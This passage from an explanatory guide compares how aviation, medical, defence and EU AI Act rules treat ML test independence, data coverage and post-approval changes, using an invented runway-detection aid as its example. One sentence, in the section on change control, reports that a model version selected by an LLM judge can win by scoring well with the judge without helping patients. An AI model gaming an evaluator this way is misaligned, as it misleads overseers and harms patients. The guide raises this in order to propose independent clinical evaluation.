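All these programmes separate test data from training data, but they differ in how strictly. EASA's basic rule for safety-related systems is that the test set must share no data points with the training and validation sets. EASA expects stricter independence for more critical systems and may allow some overlap in less critical ones.

Read literally, that rule wouldn't stop the leakage described earlier, because no two frames from the same approach are identical. The runway team should therefore define independence by airport, or at least by flight.

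AMLAS goes further by keeping the final verification data away from the model's developers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls for "sequestered" test data, which developers cannot use or inspect during development. US defence has the strictest separation. Organisations independent of the development programme run operational tests, and for major weapons programmes the law bars the contractor's employees from conducting them. The Department of Defense's manual for AI-enabled systems, DoDM 5000.101, and its 2025 guidebooks for developmental testing add that the test data should represent and cover the conditions of use.

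Under the AI Act, the provider holds the test data. For most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system, the provider also assesses its own compliance, so nobody outside the company needs to see the data before the product goes on sale.

Even an honest team can get a passing score by chance if it tests enough models, and keeping developers away from the test data protects against this. A model with a true accuracy of 94% has about a 3% chance of scoring 95% or more on a test of 2,000 approaches. If the team submits ten such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 95% is about 27%. A custodian can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts and replacing the test set after a failure.

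Independent testers often know less about the data than the people who collected it. They may not know, for example, which flights had a dirty lens or why some images are missing. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this a tension between access and independence. It recommends keeping the operator involved but requiring it to disclose how it collected the data and defined each measurement, with outside audits or replication where possible. For the runway aid, a second airline could collect and keep the test images, while the team supplies the software that calculates the corners from survey data. The airline would need to check the software's output by hand on some images, since an error in the software would affect every score.

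### How much coverage is enough

None of the programmes gives a number of records that would be enough for every model. The current text of the law, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires data sets to be "relevant, sufficiently representative", and free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible". The page's summary, which isn't legally binding, leaves out both qualifications and describes the data as "representative, and free of errors". A team that worked from the summary would aim for a standard that no large data set meets.

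EASA suggests dividing the space of operating conditions into cells and counting the records in each, as the earlier coverage tables do. It sets no minimum per cell, but recommends fixing the requirements before choosing a method, so that a team can't pick whichever measure makes its data look best. The team can base the minimum on the failure rate it wants to claim. As calculated earlier, 59 independent approaches without a failure support a claim that fewer than 5% fail, and 299 support a claim of fewer than 1%. Those figures apply to test data, and no comparable formula exists for the number of training records. The best substitute is to check whether adding more flights still improves the score at unfamiliar airports.

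EASA wants each data set to be both complete and representative, but these aims conflict when a condition is rare, as described earlier. The simplest solution is to keep two test sets, one sampled at random to estimate average performance and one with enough cases of each condition.

Article 10 permits something similar, because data sets may have the required characteristics individually or in combination. The risk is that a provider whose training data contain no fog could argue that the training and test sets are representative together because the test set includes fog. The test set would help to find the gap, but the model would still have learned nothing about fog. The provider's argument is harder to sustain because Article 10 also requires providers to identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and explain how to address them.

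A coverage count can also depend on another AI system, such as the rented model that tags the runway team's archive. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that a tool may not need its own approval if people fully and independently verify its output. The tagging model doesn't meet that condition, because people check only the images where its answers vary. The team would have to show that the model is reliable enough for the safety decisions based on its tags, or check every tag in the conditions with the fewest images.

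### What triggers a new approval

The programmes differ most in how they treat a model that changes after approval. EASA doesn't accept systems that keep learning in service. To update a model, developers must retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change process. Even a small improvement to the runway aid, made by retraining it on a few hundred new images, would have to be documented as a change.

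The FDA allows a manufacturer to seek approval for future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan has three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without submitting a new application. If an update fails the tests in the protocol, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

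An equivalent plan for the runway aid might allow the team to add images of a new type of runway light, retrain the model and release it if it passes at airports that were not in the training data. The team could do this each time an airport replaced its lights. Adding snow, however, should require a new application, because it extends the ODD and brings in hazards that the original review did not consider.

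Such a plan depends on tests that aren't biased towards the update. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) considers companies that use a language model as a judge to choose between versions of a medical system. The FDA's guidance on change control plans contains no validation thresholds for such judges, and a version can win by producing answers that the judge scores highly without helping patients. The paper proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a judge selects. It describes this proposal as still needing testing, and 19 of its 66 references are preprints.

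The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider described in advance and had assessed at the start don't count as substantial. Unlike EASA, EU law therefore has no general ban on learning in service, although an aviation rule can still prohibit it.

When a change does require new evidence, developers may not have to repeat everything. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) studies when an existing evidence record remains valid for a new version, and how often developers fail to declare all the inputs on which that decision depends. For the runway model, the answer depends on what changed:

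| Evidence | After retraining the model | After replacing the camera | After an airport changes its lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of runway corners | Still valid | Still valid | Still valid |
| Label check on existing images | Still valid | Valid for the old images only | Valid for the old images only |
| Coverage count | Recount if the data changed | Repeat with the new camera | Repeat with the new lights |
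| Accuracy tests | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat at that airport |

Rules about modifications can miss the case in the last column. When an airport replaces its lights, the product stays the same, so a rule that applies only to product changes requires nothing, even though the evidence no longer supports the claim at that airport. Duties to monitor products in service partly fill this gap. Some systems also connect monitoring to the assurance case, so that a fall in performance triggers a new safety evaluation. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes such links between monitoring and certification as part of continuous assurance. These links work only if the team writes down which changes in the world would make each piece of evidence out of date.

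### When records stand in for performance

Much of an approval file records what people did, such as holding reviews, storing versions and signing forms. Critics object that readers mistake these records for evidence that a model performs well. A team can document every step of its data collection and still produce a model that fails at dusk.

Lin and colleagues make a related but narrower argument about data that companies collect for regulators. California, for example, has required companies that test self-driving cars to report each disengagement, meaning each time the automated system hands control back or a safety driver takes over. People use the reports to compare companies, although the state's motor vehicle department doesn't present them as a ranking. A company may report more disengagements than another because it tests on busier streets, or because it tells its drivers to intervene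 early, even if early intervention is safer.

The same thing could happen with the runway aid. Suppose two airlines use identical copies of the model, which misses the runway on 1% of daylight approaches and 10% of dusk approaches:

| | Airline A | Airline B |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Share at dusk | 10% | 50% |
| Reported misses | 190 | 110 |
| Misses per 100 approaches | 1.9 | 5.5 |

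The two airlines' systems are the same, but only comparing them separately in daylight and at dusk shows this. Airline A's system looks worse by number of reports, while airline B's looks almost three times as bad by rate.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which states before anyone interprets the data what ability the claim concerns, how many opportunities for failure there were, which conditions the claim covers, and who recorded the events and how. They cite a study of 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo taxi trips as a better comparison than raw crash counts, because it relates crashes to distance travelled. The study still depends on comparing the taxis with human drivers in similar conditions. It also shows the tension between access and independence, since Waymo had mileage data that outsiders lacked.

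The paper makes an argument about method and doesn't measure how often regulators or companies misread such data. Its detailed examples all come from driving. It isn't about records of the development process, such as reviews and version histories, so it supports the broader objection only by analogy.

Defenders of process requirements can reply that good standards already treat paperwork alone as insufficient. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes the rules for evidence in DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. Evidence must support the specific objective for which the developer cites it, pass review by someone who didn't produce it, and be consistent with the other records. These rules answer the objection in principle, but they don't show how carefully reviewers apply them to machine learning, where reviewers have much less experience.

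Some claims can't be checked by testing the model. If a test set includes airports from the training data, the score looks excellent, and assessors can find the overlap in the collection log but not in the score. The log also records whether 10,000 images came from 400 flights or four. In interviews, mostly with people in the car industry, *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) found a need to match each kind of data with evidence for the particular claim it supports. A record is the appropriate evidence that test flights were independent, while a test is the appropriate evidence that the model is 95% accurate.

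Testing performance under shift can also take little computing. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) used magnetic sensor data collected underground over nearly three years to test models on devices left out of training and on later recordings. A minimal version of its protocol trains one model design 59 times without certain devices and retests it once on later data, using 0.68% of the full study's computing. The paper links such tests to the AI Act's requirements for risk management, declared accuracy and monitoring after sale. Repeated training shows how much the score depends on chance during training, but it doesn't add devices, places or years to the data, and these usually cost more to obtain than computing.

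The objection therefore holds for any file that contains records but no test results, though it would be wrong to conclude that the records are unnecessary. A reviewer with little time should start with the results for each condition, then use the records to check whether the test is credible.

### A data plan for the runway model

The team can set out these requirements in a short plan before it collects more data. The plan below is for the invented runway aid, and the team would have to justify the numbers in it to the regulator.

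The starting ODD is narrower than the original. In the earlier test, only day or dusk approaches in clear weather or rain passed with confidence, and they made up 87% of approaches. The new ODD also leaves out the airport with the new lights, which handles about a tenth of all approaches. If conditions at that airport are typical, the aid would cover about 78% of approaches. The ODD also excludes snow on the runway. This leaves 24 combinations of two kinds of light, two of weather, two surfaces and three distances.

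| Requirement | Evidence | Acceptance level | Owner | Trigger for new work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ODD lists every condition that matters | Expert review and a log of 500 pilot flights across all seasons | No unresolved comments; at most 5% of further flights expected in an unseen state | Safety engineer | A flight meets an unlisted condition |
| Training data cover the ODD | Count of flights for each combination | At least 20 flights from five airports in all 24 | Data manager | New route, or a change to the ODD |
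| Labels are correct | 400 random images checked against survey data | At most two wrong | Reviewer who did not label them | New camera, supplier or labelling tool |
| Test data are independent | Collection log | No airport in both training and test data | Second airline | Developers see the test images or use the scores for tuning |
| The model is accurate in each condition | 250 approaches in each of the four combinations of light and weather | At most five misses in each | Second airline | New model, camera or image-processing software |
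| The system rejects inputs outside the ODD | 299 approaches at night or in fog or snow | The aid gives no answer on any of them | Systems engineer | Change to the ODD or the input checks |
| The model stays accurate in service | Audit of 230 random flights each quarter | Fewer than nine misses | Airline safety office | Nine misses, or a cluster at one airport |
| Changes stay within the approved plan | Change record and new test results | Every affected row passes again | Certification manager | Any change that the plan does not list |

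The accuracy row allows at most five misses in 250 approaches because that puts the lower end of the 95% interval for accuracy just above 95%. A model with a true miss rate of 5% in a given condition would pass that test only about 1.3% of the time. If its miss rate were 5% in all four conditions, it would have about a 5% chance of passing at least one test by luck. The tests also reject some good models. A model that misses 1% of approaches in every condition has an 85% chance of passing all four tests, but one that misses 2% has only a 14% chance. If the team expects its model to miss about 2%, it should plan before testing starts to use more than 250 approaches in each condition.

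The limit of two wrong labels in a sample of 400 supports a claim that fewer than about 1.6% of all labels are wrong. The minimum of 20 training flights is less well supported and is only a starting point.

The plan also assigns responsibility for decisions that people might otherwise avoid. If an audit traces a cluster of misses to another airport with new lights, the safety office switches off the aid there. The approved plan lists new lights as a permitted change, so the team can retrain the model and send it to the second airline for testing without a new application.

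Snow is not on the list of permitted changes. If a pilot reports that the aid gave an answer on a snow-covered runway, the safety engineer stops its use at airports where snow is forecast, and the systems engineer corrects the input checks. The team then either keeps snow outside the ODD or collects data and applies for a new approval.
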